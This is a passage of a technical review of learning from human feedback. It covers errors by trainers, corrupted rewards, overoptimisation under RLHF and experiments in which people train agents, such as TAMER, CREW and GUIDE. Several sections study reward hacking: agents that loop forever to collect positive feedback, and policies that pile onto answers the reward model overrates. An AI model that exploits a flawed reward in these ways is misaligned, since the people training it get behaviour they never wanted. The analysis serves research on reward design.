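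The method assumes that errors depend only on the true reward, not on the state. It also needs C, which Wang and colleagues can estimate when the true reward for each action in each state is fixed. They treat the combined result of repeated observations as the truth and count deviations from it. This works for slips, but if a trainer approves of the same bad move every time, her labels agree perfectly and the estimated error rate for that move is zero.

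### Praise that keeps the agent from finishing

Without the correction, the generous trainer's feedback averages 0.8 for a good move and −0.4 for a bad one, which equals 0.6 times the true reward plus 0.2. Multiplying by 0.6 does not change the ranking of policies, but adding 0.2 can when the task ends at a goal. A policy that takes longer to reach the goal collects more of the extra reward, whereas in a task that never ends, every policy collects the same extra amount, 0.2/(1 − γ).

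On the three-by-three board, where each move has a reward of −1, suppose a trainer adds the same bonus to every move. With a bonus of 0.9, each move earns −0.1, and the direct four-move route is still best. With a bonus of 1.2, each move earns +0.2. At γ = 0.99, the direct route is then worth 0.79, while stepping back and forth between two squares forever is worth 0.2/0.01 = 20, even though the trainer has not ranked any move wrongly. Adding a reward for reaching the water would make the direct route best again only if that reward exceeded 19.8, about a hundred times the net reward for a move.

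This is the positive circuits problem again, and it arises only when an agent maximises its reward well. When Knox and Stone ran their 19 Mountain Car models at γ = 1, the agents failed at the task but collected more predicted human reward per episode than at γ = 0, for every model. The learning algorithm worked, but maximising predicted human reward at γ = 1 was the wrong objective for the task.

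Trainers can partly adapt to the discount factor. In the maze, everyone who trained an agent at γ = 0 gave more positive than negative feedback, but at γ = 0.99 and above most gave more negative. Even so, agents often failed to reach the goal. At each discount factor, all the agents that never reached it had received a higher ratio of positive to negative feedback than any agent that did, and the ratio that separated the two groups fell as γ rose. These comparisons rest on only seven to ten trainers per discount factor.

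Much of the problem disappeared when the task continued after the agent reached the goal, but only for agents that planned well. When Knox and Stone's agents updated nearby squares more often than distant ones, as many practical algorithms do, performance fell even in the continuing task. Knox and Stone attribute the drop to further problems with positive feedback.

A generous rating of one complete chatbot answer does less harm because there is no loop to prolong. In a test reported in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models stayed about as accurate when all ratings shifted systematically, but became less accurate when the errors were random. A systematic error can therefore leave the policy unchanged if it affects all the options equally.

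### Errors tied to particular situations

Suppose instead that the centre square has a shiny tile that looks like water on the trainer's screen, and she approves whenever the robot stops there. She is right about the other eight squares. Repeating the training does not help, because the tile looks the same each time.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies reward errors that can differ from state to state. Each state has a true reward, which a corruption function turns into the reward the agent observes. The agent knows neither the function nor the true reward. The errors might come from a broken sensor, a software bug or a misled supervisor. The paper measures the damage by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than the best policy would have.

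The impossibility result assumes that rewards lie at evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, and that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Under these assumptions, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 on the tile and 0 elsewhere. In one world these observations are correct. In the mirror world, the tile is worth 0 and every other square is worth 1, and the corruption function reverses every reward. The robot sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Over ten steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 10, so if it earns 9 in one, it earns 1 in the other.

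Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. Nobody would train a robot under such conditions. Their other negative result is more worrying because it holds in much easier tasks, with three extra assumptions:

- Only a limited number of states are corrupt, and this number can be as low as two.
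- The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes.
- Good states are common. For example, at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of one half or more.

Even so, Everitt and colleagues construct tasks in which the agent's regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. If all nine squares of the board might be corrupt, the agent loses about 0.89 per step out of a possible 1. This result holds for an ordinary agent and also for one that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. The second agent is more careful but still cannot tell which squares are corrupt, so it settles on the one that looks best given its prior beliefs, and that square may be the worst. The proof shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are.

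Part of the difficulty is that the agent learns about a state's reward only when it is in that state, so it gets no evidence against a false high reward. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can recover the true rewards if it can also learn about each state from elsewhere. It needs either one source it knows to be reliable or more than 2q sources, of which at most q are corrupt. If one source is corrupt, three are enough because the other two form a majority.

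This result applies well to faulty sensors, whose error depends on where the agent is when it observes. It applies less well to people, and Everitt and colleagues say that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. If the tile looks like water to every trainer, they will all make the same mistake, and a vote among them won't correct it.

### How far more trainers help

Suppose each trainer's score for a behaviour contains an error that all trainers share, with a variance of 0.09, and an error of her own, with a variance of 0.36. If the trainers' own errors are independent, averaging the scores of n trainers leaves

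error variance = 0.09 + 0.36/n

The error variance is 0.45 with one trainer, 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 with nine, and 0.094 with a hundred. It never falls below 0.09, the variance of the error the trainers share. Five trainers with completely independent errors would already reach 0.09, so no number of trainers with this shared error can do better than those five.

The scores do not show the shared error, because trainers who make the same mistake do not disagree about it. A researcher who estimates the uncertainty of the nine-trainer average from the spread of the scores will get √0.04, or 0.2, but the typical error is actually √0.13, or 0.36.

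Voting has a similar limit, and can increase errors on some comparisons. Suppose trainers err 10% of the time on ordinary comparisons, which make up 90% of the total, and 70% of the time on the remaining 10%, which are misleading. One trainer gets 16% of all comparisons wrong. A majority vote among nine independent trainers reduces this to about 9%, but raises the error rate on misleading comparisons from 70% to 90%. Almost all the remaining errors are on those comparisons, where a typical vote is six to three for the wrong answer. If a learner assumes that each trainer is correct with probability 0.8, as in the Advise formula, such a vote will lead it to assign 98% probability to the wrong answer.

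The labels alone may not be enough to identify which comparisons are misleading. A recorded preference of 0.62 is equally consistent with a true preference of 0.7 with 20% of labels flipped and a true preference of 0.3 with 80% flipped. *CleanRM* (2026) similarly argues that noisy feedback on single answers is generally not enough to identify error rates that vary from item to item, so it assumes that the developer also has a small set of correct labels.

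Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, try to train reward models without clean labels. They first show that if the label for answer x is wrong with probability ρ(x), the average loss in standard training is 1 − ρ(x) times the loss on the correct label plus ρ(x) times the loss on wrong ones. Errors therefore dominate where ρ(x) is high. Their method leaves out labels that clash with those of similar answers. They prove a bound on the loss that error-free labels would give, but it covers only the answers the method keeps and includes a term for the errors still among them. If trainers misjudge a whole group of similar answers, the wrong labels agree with each other, so the method is unlikely to remove them.

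### Why agents pick overrated behaviour

Since an agent picks the behaviour that Ĥ rates highest, it tends to pick one with a large error in its favour.

Suppose all behaviours are equally good, with a true reward of 0, and the errors in Ĥ follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ĥ is then unbiased, but the highest prediction averages about 1.5 among 10 behaviours, 2.5 among 100, and 3.2 among 1,000. The more behaviours the agent tries, the more it overestimates the one it picks.

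If behaviours do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. When true quality and errors are normally distributed, the real share equals the variance of true quality divided by the sum of the quality and error variances. If true quality has a variance of 1, about 69% of the lead is real with one trainer from the earlier example, and 88% with nine. The error that trainers share keeps this figure below 92%, however many trainers there are.

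Rare, large errors are more dangerous, and their effect depends on how hard the agent optimises. In RLHF for language models, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If λ is the strength of this penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(Ĥ/λ)

Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in 1,000 times, and Ĥ mistakenly rates that answer five points above all the others, which it rates equally. With the same reward model, the bad answer appears 0.3% of the time when λ = 5, 13% when λ = 1, and 96% when λ = 0.5.

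These errors can arise even when the trainer is unbiased. McKinney and colleagues simulated trainers whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the true reward. In their two-room task, the original agent mostly stayed in the inner room, so Ĥ had few labels for the outer room and sometimes overestimated the reward there. If such an estimate was higher than any in the inner room, a newly trained agent could pursue it, and some of these agents earned almost nothing.

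Averaging five reward models helped because the averaged predictions varied less where there was little data, which lowered the false peaks. However, averaging does not remove errors that the trainers share, because all reward models that learn from those trainers learn the same errors.

Another option, which Everitt and colleagues suggest, is for the agent to optimise less strictly by choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards. If 100 states look good and one is corrupt, this agent picks the corrupt one 1% of the time, whereas a strict maximiser may pick it every time. The approach works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

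### A wrong model of the trainer

Every correction for a trainer's errors assumes a model of how she makes them, and that model can be wrong. Suppose a trainer errs 5% of the time, but the developer assumes 20%. A true preference probability of 0.95 is then observed as 0.905, and the correction turns this into (0.905 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.175, an impossible probability. A learner that tries to fit it will increase the reward gap without limit. If she errs 20% of the time and the developer assumes 5%, a true probability of 0.7 is corrected to only 0.63, and the gap stays too small. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known error rate in their proofs but choose it by cross-validation in practice.

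A wrong assumption about how a person plans can distort the inferred reward more than a wrong assumption about her error rate. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, studies learners that infer a reward from how people act. In one example, a person in a grid world looks at most four steps ahead. She heads for the reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away for her to consider. A learner that assumes she plans well concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. Across the simulated tasks, a wrong model of the person made the inferred reward less accurate, and this effect was much larger than that of the irrationality itself. Some kinds of irrationality made the reward easier to infer if the learner knew about them.

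Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, and even a small error in the model can lead an agent to infer a very wrong reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of demonstrations with such actions, the proof constructs a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions in every state but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. Closeness to the model is measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

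The construction makes this person unusually likely to take exactly the actions in the data, but only for certain true rewards. Each of these peaks in probability is so narrow that it barely affects the divergence, yet every action in the data falls on one. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the person's bias would have to match the recorded data point by point.

Under stronger assumptions they get a reassuring result:

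expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.1, the bound is 0.4, and halving the divergence halves it. The result assumes that the data would identify a single true reward if the model were right. It also assumes that actual and modelled behaviour are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, where c measures how strongly. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

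They also bound the divergence for particular biases, such as valuing the future too little, but these bounds can be so loose that they guarantee almost nothing. For example, with four actions and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 720 if the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the person's is 0.9.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner inferred the pad's location more accurately as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards how these people played. No small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

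The theorems and experiments both concern demonstrations, so they apply to scores and comparisons only by analogy. They also assume one true reward. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better models of people would not settle whose reward to learn when people's values differ.

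## Experiments in which people train agents live

The theory predicts which errors can change a policy, but only experiments with people can show how much the agents they train differ. Some experimenters let the agent learn from the trainer's feedback alone. Others also give it the environment reward, so it can learn something even if the trainer's feedback is useless. In most of these experiments, only one agent per trainer counted for each task, so it is hard to tell good trainers from lucky ones.

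### The first trainers

Before 2009, two research groups had used animal-training methods to teach tricks to a robotic dog and a simulated one. Knox and Stone note that neither group used an explicit measure of its agents' performance. Knox and Stone used one in the first TAMER experiments, in which nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents.

In Tetris, the human-trained agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game of the scored run. Knox and Stone never got Sarsa(λ), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, much beyond 30 lines, even after hundreds of games. Human training was faster than the other methods but didn't produce the best final play. Programs that search directly for a good policy had already cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the first 500.

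In Mountain Car, each person trained three agents for 20 episodes per agent, which takes roughly six minutes at about 120 steps per episode. Agents from the best five trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa(λ) in the experiment, while agents from the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for longer runs. Part of this gap is luck, because Knox and Stone picked the two groups by their results.

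At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program, and this made little visible difference. The four Mountain Car trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other 15, or marginally better. But groups of four and 15 are too small to reliably reveal a difference of less than about one and a half standard deviations, so a moderate advantage for either group could have gone undetected. The trainers also had little opportunity to use technical knowledge, since they did not know how the agent learned.

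The original TAMER used a linear model for Ĥ, which works poorly on raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network and had nine people train agents to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen image. Each person played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. A session typically produced about 1,000 pieces of feedback.

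After seven minutes, the agents scored higher on average than the trainers. By the end, six of the nine agents played better than their own trainers. A trainer therefore does not have to be a good player to teach well, presumably because recognising a good roll is easier than bowling one. However, two games are weak evidence of how well a person plays, especially if she is still learning the controls.

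Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER, on the same images and for the same time, but those agents did not learn a useful policy. Warnell and colleagues attribute this to TAMER's linear model. If they are right, a study that used only the original TAMER would have found almost no difference between trainers, because all of them would have seemed ineffective.

Warnell and colleagues published a learning curve for each of the nine trainers, but these curves cannot show how much the trainers differed. Each trainer trained only one agent, and scores rose and fell during training, which Warnell and colleagues attribute to randomness in the learning algorithm. An agent's final score therefore depended partly on when the 15 minutes ran out.

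### Agents that also receive the environment reward

If a trainer makes mistakes, the environment reward may correct them. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with reward models from two of their 19 Mountain Car trainers. One model ranked near the middle of the group by total environment reward, and the other ranked first. They kept each model fixed and tried eight ways of combining it with the environment reward in a Sarsa(λ) agent.

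Two methods earned the most reward over the whole run. In one, the agent adds a weighted Ĥ to its own value estimates whenever it picks an action. In the other, it copies the TAMER agent's choice with a probability that starts at 1. The weight or probability falls by 2% after each episode, leaving it at 13% of its starting value after 100 episodes and 0.03% after 400. The model of the trainer's feedback therefore guides the agent while the agent knows little, and loses its influence before its mistakes can hold the agent back.

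Most of the eight methods gave similar results with either model, so R removed much of the difference between a middling trainer and the best one. One exception was a method that gives the agent an extra option, "do what the TAMER agent would do", and makes that option look attractive at first. This method clearly helped with the best trainer's model, but the agent learned much worse with the middling trainer's model.

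Knox and Stone repeated each combination at least 30 times, for 500 episodes each. Luck in the learning algorithm largely averages out over that many runs, which makes this comparison of two trainers' models cleaner than most. But each model came from a single training session, and the same person might have produced a better or worse one on another day. Knox and Stone also compared the best model with a middling one and did not try a poor trainer's model, where the environment reward would have had the most to correct.

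People can also help an agent by telling it what to do, without scoring anything. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020), 11 people aged 16 to 24 advised a simulated robot arm that sorted six objects by colour and shape. Each person chose 100 consecutive actions for the arm, enough for about five or six attempts at the task. The agent stored these along with 900 random actions, then learned from the task's reward for 300 episodes without further help. It earned 0.4 points for each object it placed correctly and 1 for the last one, so a perfect episode was worth 3 points and 300 perfect episodes were worth 900.

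Agents with human advice collected 590 points on average, against 370 for ten agents without advice. Moreira and colleagues also single out three trainers whose agents collected 561, 604 and 630 points, and report improvements of 111% to 137% for these agents. These percentages are so high because the baseline is a single unadvised agent that collected only 266 points. Compared with the unadvised average of 370, the improvements are 52% to 70%.

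The highest and lowest totals among the three trainers' agents are 69 points apart. That gap may be due to chance, since the weak unadvised agent fell 104 points below its group's average without a trainer. Advice may well make results more consistent, but one agent per trainer is too few to check this. The trainer whose agent had the lowest total did give wrong advice at the start, and that agent earned less at first. By the end, all the agents behaved similarly, with or without advice.

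The paper's p-values also overstate how certain the results are. The p-value for human advice compared with no advice is 6 × 10⁻¹². This is consistent with a test that treats the 300 episodes as independent observations, although only about ten agents per group produced them.

### Hundreds of museum visitors

The experiments above all used small groups of trainers. But for *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) recruited 561 visitors at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 209 adults and 352 children, aged 6 to 72. The visitors used TAMER to train agents for Infinite Mario, a test problem based on the video game. Agents could learn to play it from either adults' or children's feedback.

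The experiment mainly compared ways of motivating trainers. Trainers in the control group saw how well their own agent was doing. A second group saw the same display, and Li and colleagues told them to use facial expressions as well as keypresses to train the agent. A competitive group also saw the scores and ranks of the people training alongside them, usually family or friends. A fourth group competed in the same way and was also told to use facial expressions. In every group, the agents learned only from the keypresses.

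Competition led people to give slightly more feedback. The effect size r, which runs from 0 for no difference to 1 for completely separate groups, was 0.10 without facial expressions and 0.06 with them. The effects on the agents' scores were also small, with r between 0.04 and 0.06 and p-values between 0.21 and 0.30. Li and colleagues conclude that competition can motivate people to train better agents, but the agents' scores do not support this. If the four groups were of similar size, the experiment would probably have detected an effect of 0.17, so the display probably had little effect, at least for these visitors and this game.

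Li and colleagues write that the effects differed between males and females and between children and adults, but their two-page abstract gives no figures and does not identify which group did better. Despite the large sample, it therefore gives no reason to expect better feedback from one age group or gender. Even with figures, the comparison would need some care because families trained together in one room, and children who watch their parents' scores are not independent observations.

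### Fifty trainers and six tests

Age and gender are crude descriptions of a trainer anyway. Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024), in *CREW*, measured abilities that might matter more directly, such as reaction time and spatial reasoning. CREW is a software platform on which people and agents can work together, and it can run many sessions in parallel, so the researchers got through 50 trainers in a week. Each person spent about ten minutes on six tests:

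- **Eye alignment:** line up a ball on one side of the screen with a target on the other.
- **Reflex:** click as soon as the screen turns from yellow to green.
- **Theory of behaviour:** watch a ball move in a fixed pattern for five seconds, then predict where it will be one second after it starts moving again.
- **Mental rotation:** find the one piece out of three that no rotation can turn into the target piece.
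- **Mental fitting:** find the one piece out of three that fits together with the target piece.
- **Spatial mapping:** watch a video of an agent in a maze with a narrow field of view, then pick out the maze from three similar ones.

Each person then trained one agent in each of three games. In Bowling, the agent rolls ten balls and earns a point for every pin, up to 100. In Find Treasure, it has 15 seconds to reach a treasure in a maze that it can see only in part. In Hide-and-Seek, it has 15 seconds to catch an opponent that runs away when it comes into view. In these two maze games, the agent loses a point for each step and earns ten for succeeding. The trainers learned from instruction videos that they should get the agent to knock down as many pins as possible, or to reach the target as quickly as possible, so their goal matched R.

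Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, used the same platform, games and tests, again with 50 adults who had no training for the job. They changed the way in which the agent learns:

| | CREW | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Two buttons, positive and negative | Position of the mouse on a scale, read at every step |
| What the agent learns from | Feedback alone | Feedback plus R |
| Training with a person | 5 minutes in Bowling, 10 in each maze game | 10 minutes in each game |
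| Training without a person | None | Another 10 minutes, with Ĥ in the person's place |
| Allowance for reaction time | Spreads credit over the period from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the click in Bowling, 0.2 to 1 second in the maze games | Assumes a delay of exactly 2 seconds in Bowling, 1 second in the maze games |

The CREW experiment used a version of Deep TAMER for games with a continuous range of actions, such as walking to any point on the floor. The agent cannot check the predicted feedback for every possible action, so a second neural network learns to propose the one with the highest prediction.

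The GUIDE agent adds the feedback for each step to that step's environment reward, and maximises the sum over time with γ = 0.99. Adding the environment reward can hide a trainer's mistake from the agent's score if the mistaken feedback is small enough. Suppose someone training the robot on the three-by-three board gives +0.5 whenever it bumps into a wall and 0 for every other move. An agent that learns from her feedback alone will bump into walls forever. An agent that adds her feedback to the environment reward gets −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for a bump, which is still a loss, so it walks straight to the water. If she gives +1.5 for a bump, the second agent gets −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, and both agents stay at the wall.

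An agent in the CREW experiment thus had nothing to learn from except its trainer, and a trainer who pressed buttons at random would have produced a useless agent. CREW is therefore the better test of whether people's feedback is good enough on its own. A GUIDE agent with the same trainer could still have learned from R, though the random feedback might have slowed it down. The trainer's contribution in GUIDE is best measured as the difference between the agent's score and the score of agents that learned from R alone. For example, if agents without a trainer reached the treasure 40% of the time, and two people's agents reached it 45% and 70% of the time, they added 5 and 30 percentage points.

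The environment reward R may widen the gap between trainers early in training and narrow it later. An agent that wanders around a maze at random rarely finds the treasure, so at first it learns little from R. A good trainer can steer it to the treasure, where it collects the reward for success. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents explored the maze more efficiently than agents with R alone, but later in training the two groups explored at about the same rate. This comparison used only the 15 trainers with the highest test scores, so it may not apply to the rest.

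### Do the tests predict who trains well?

In the CREW experiment, Zhang and colleagues expected people with higher test scores to train better agents. The overall test score correlated positively with the agents' scores in all three games, and the correlation was clear in Find Treasure (p < 0.01). With 50 trainers, a correlation must be at least 0.36 to reach that level, so the test score would account for at least 13% of the variance in the agents' scores in that game.

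The 15 people with the highest test scores also trained better agents, on average, than the whole group did, most visibly in Find Treasure. This comparison is fairer than the one between the best and worst TAMER trainers, because people took the test before training an agent, so luck in training could not affect their scores.

Three of the tests predicted scores in Find Treasure: theory of behaviour, mental rotation and mental fitting. This is plausible, since judging a step through a maze requires picturing where it leads. In Hide-and-Seek, people with faster reflexes trained better agents. Zhang and colleagues call this link significant in their text, but the chart's caption lists significant correlations only for Find Treasure. No test clearly predicted scores in Bowling, perhaps because the score for each stage of training came from a single game of ten rolls, compared with 100 episodes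 in the maze games.

Some of these correlations might be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues did not analyse spatial mapping, which leaves five tests and three games, or 15 correlations. If none of the abilities mattered, fewer than one of the 15 would pass the usual 5% threshold on average, but three or four did. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this. Still, the evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because mental rotation and mental fitting require much the same skill and are closer to one result than two.

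The researchers left out spatial mapping because, after they removed outliers, everyone did equally well on it. Their rule removes any score more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the group. If everyone in the middle half has the same score, that range is zero, and the rule removes everyone with a different score. It may have removed the differences the test was meant to find.

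The true links could also be stronger than the measured ones. Each test had only six trials. Someone who would get two thirds of all rotation questions right in the long run will typically be off by about 19 percentage points on six of them. The agents' scores contain luck too. Noise on both sides pulls a correlation towards zero:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the agents' scores)

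Reliability here is the share of the variance that would be repeated if the same people did everything again. A reliability of 0.64 for the agents' scores would match the earlier example with three trainers. If the test has a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.37 with these reliabilities, close to the minimum for Find Treasure.

The GUIDE experiment produced similar results. Zhang and colleagues report that mental rotation and mental fitting best predicted overall success, and that people with faster reactions again trained better Hide-and-Seek agents. The strength of the overall correlation is unclear because their preprint gives the coefficient as 7.522, and no correlation can be greater than 1. If the accompanying p-value of 0.001 is right and the analysis covers all 50 trainers, the correlation would be about 0.45. The agreement between the two experiments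 is encouraging, but both come from the same laboratory, and if some people took part in both, the second does not independently confirm the first.

Neither set of correlations shows that the abilities themselves make someone a better trainer. People who play a lot of video games might have quick reactions, do well on computer tests and also know what good play looks like. In that case, practicing mental rotation would not improve their feedback. Zhang and colleagues call their analysis of the CREW experiment an early exploration and draw no general conclusion from it.

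The link with reflexes may depend on the algorithm as much as on the trainer. The GUIDE researchers chose the fixed delays of one and two seconds after trying the games themselves. If a trainer takes half a second longer than they did, the algorithm attaches her feedback to the wrong steps, even if she judges every step correctly. Measuring each person's delay beforehand might reduce this disadvantage.

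Different tests predicted success in different games, which suggests there may be no single talent for training agents. Someone who is good at teaching an agent to explore a maze could be average at teaching it to chase an opponent. Researchers could test this with the CREW data, since each person trained agents in all three games. The published analysis correlates people's success in each game with their test scores, but not with their success in the other games.

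### How many trainers succeed

An average over 50 trainers can hide a group whose agents learned nothing. So in the GUIDE experiment, Zhang and colleagues also measured what share of trainers got their agent to each of a series of scores, and how quickly. In Bowling, the share was about the same for GUIDE as for the version of Deep TAMER that learns from feedback alone. In both maze games, the share was larger for GUIDE at each score. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that GUIDE is more robust to differences between trainers.

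It probably does, but R accounts for part of the result. Some agents would have reached the easier scores by learning from R alone. To see how many trainers made a difference, one would also have to count how many agents reach each score in the same time without a trainer.

The comparison of averages did include agents with R and no trainer. In the maze games, GUIDE agents had a success rate up to 30% higher than these agents and reached the same level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE agents also beat agents that learned from feedback alone by up to 40 percentage points. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. Adding ten minutes of feedback from untrained people to R can thus help agents a good deal, at least in mazes where the reward for success is hard to find.

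The additional ten minutes without a person may increase the effect of a trainer's mistakes. Ĥ then replaces her, and it always predicts the same feedback for the same action in the same state. If she became stricter as the agent improved, Ĥ averages her old and new standards. Summing feedback at γ = 0.99 also reintroduces some risk of positive circuits, although the 15-second episodes limit how long any loop can last.

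Zhang and colleagues report strong individual differences between trainers and write that they have not yet tried to reduce them. It is still unclear how much of the spread is due to trainers, but an experiment to find out would not need to be much larger. Training a second Find Treasure agent would have taken each person in the CREW experiment another ten minutes. If trainers account for 64% of the variance, as in the earlier example, having 50 people train two agents each would give a 95% confidence interval for that share of roughly 44% to 78%.

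## Why trainers with the same goal give different feedback

Two trainers with the same goal, equally quick reflexes and equal ability on spatial tests like those in the CREW experiment can still score the same move differently. Each has to decide how much credit a half-right attempt deserves, whether a good move needs any comment, and whether to praise a clumsy agent for something they would criticise in a skilled one. Most learning algorithms assume a particular answer to each of these questions, so a trainer who answers differently may teach badly even if they never press the wrong key.

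### Partial credit in a card game

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Georgiou and colleagues using the card game Set. The cards vary in number, shape, colour and fill, with three possible values for each. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. Each board in the experiment had 12 cards, which gives 220 possible combinations of three, and only one of these was a set.

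A wrong pick can be nearly right in two ways. It can contain up to two cards from the correct set, and it can satisfy the rule on up to three of the four features. Let c be the number of correct cards and f the number of features that satisfy the rule, so that the set itself has c = 3 and f = 4. Suppose one trainer scores only the cards, with the formula 1 + 3c, and another scores only the rule, with 1 + 2.25f:

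| Robot's pick | Cards only | Rule only |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct cards, one feature right | 7 | 3.25 |
| No correct cards, three features right | 1 | 7.75 |
| The set | 10 | 10 |

They agree completely about the goal but rank the two failures in opposite orders.

In the experiment, 36 people each scored the robot's same 34 picks across eight boards. The robot followed a script that varied c and f separately, and it did not learn during the session. People tried each board themselves first and failed to find the set within a minute on 60% of attempts. This probably did little harm to their feedback, because the computer then showed them the answer. How hard they found a board was almost uncorrelated with the scores they gave the robot on it (r = 0.01).

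Georgiou and colleagues then fitted a formula to each person's scores, with one weight for c and one for f. The formulas accounted for 84% of the variance in a person's scores on average, and at least 61% for every person. Seven people had a statistically significant weight only on the rule, nine only on the cards, and 20 on both. Their answers in later interviews matched these weights.

The fit is a little less impressive than it looks, because the gap between right and wrong picks alone accounts for about 57% of the variance in the pooled scores, by a rough calculation from the published averages. Eight of the 34 picks were correct, and these almost always got a 10. 34 scores are also too few to show that a weight is exactly zero, so some of the 16 people who seemed to use only one factor may have given the other a little weight.

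### What the strategies did to the learner

To test whether these differences mattered, Georgiou and colleagues trained a separate neural network on the scores from each person's formula. They generated ten million boards, reduced to eight cards, each with a random pick. Each network learned to predict its formula's score from the raw cards. To play, it predicted a score for each of the 56 possible picks and chose the one with the highest.

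On 1,000 new boards, the networks found the set 62.9% of the time on average, but the worst found it only 3.2% of the time and the best 100%. Picking at random would succeed 1.8% of the time. The standard deviation was 41 percentage points, close to the maximum of about 48 possible with this average, so many of the networks must have either nearly mastered the game or hardly learned it.

Differences in feedback strategy can explain this spread, and luck in training may have contributed, since each strategy was used to train only one network. Random errors by the trainers can't explain it, because each formula always gave the same score to the same pick on the same board. Neither can different goals, because as long as neither weight is negative, every formula scores the set highest on every board, and a perfect learner would win with any of them.

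Georgiou and colleagues do not report which strategies taught best. Scores for the rule are plausibly easier to learn from, because f depends only on the three cards in the pick, whereas a network has to find the set on the board before it can predict c. The trainer had the answer on her screen, so partial credit for correct cards may have seemed helpful to her.

Knowing about machine learning did not clearly make people better teachers. Networks trained by the 12 people who knew at least a fair amount about it did not differ significantly from those trained by the other 24 (p = 0.13). Familiarity with AI (p = 0.25) and with Set (p = 0.27) made no significant difference either. But the groups were small, and a larger study might find a real difference for machine learning, where the test statistic implies that a network from one group beat one from the other about 65% of the time (50% would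 mean no difference). The results do support Georgiou and colleagues' more modest advice not to assume that people who understand the task or the technology will teach better.

It is less clear how well the main result generalizes. The networks learned from labels on random picks, whereas a reinforcement learner chooses its own moves, and its trainer can change her approach if she sees it failing. Each formula also extends 34 scores to ten million boards by assuming that every additional correct card is worth the same. The experiment used only one game and one network design, and a different network might have learned well from the strategies that failed with this one. Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of reward functions depends on the learner, and the same may be true of feedback strategies.

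### What silence means

The people in the Set experiment had to score every pick. Someone training an agent live can also give no feedback, and what that means depends on her strategy. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and ignore the rest, so a dog that gets no treat has done something wrong. Other trainers respond only to mistakes, so their silence means approval.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, counted how often people use each approach. Their volunteers taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats that came from the four sides of the screen, and could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers repeated the task with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, some of whom trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead. They classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct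 moves and more than half of the wrong ones:

| Strategy | Correct move | Wrong move | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 41% | 86% |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 55% | 11% |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 3% | 1% |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 1% | 2% |

Some of the volunteers came from online dog-training groups. In the first of the two volunteer studies, people with more experience training dogs were more likely to focus on rewards. This probably explains much of the difference between the columns. The agent's appearance had no significant effect on strategy. In about 15% of the sessions in that first study, the trainer changed strategy halfway through, most often from reward-focused to balanced. One volunteer didn't punish early mistakes because the dog was new to the task, but punished later ones.

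Loftin and colleagues turned this into a model with three numbers. The trainer misjudges a move with probability ε. If she thinks the move was correct, she stays silent with probability μ₊, and if she thinks it was wrong, with probability μ₋. The probability of silence is then

after a correct move: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

after a wrong move: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

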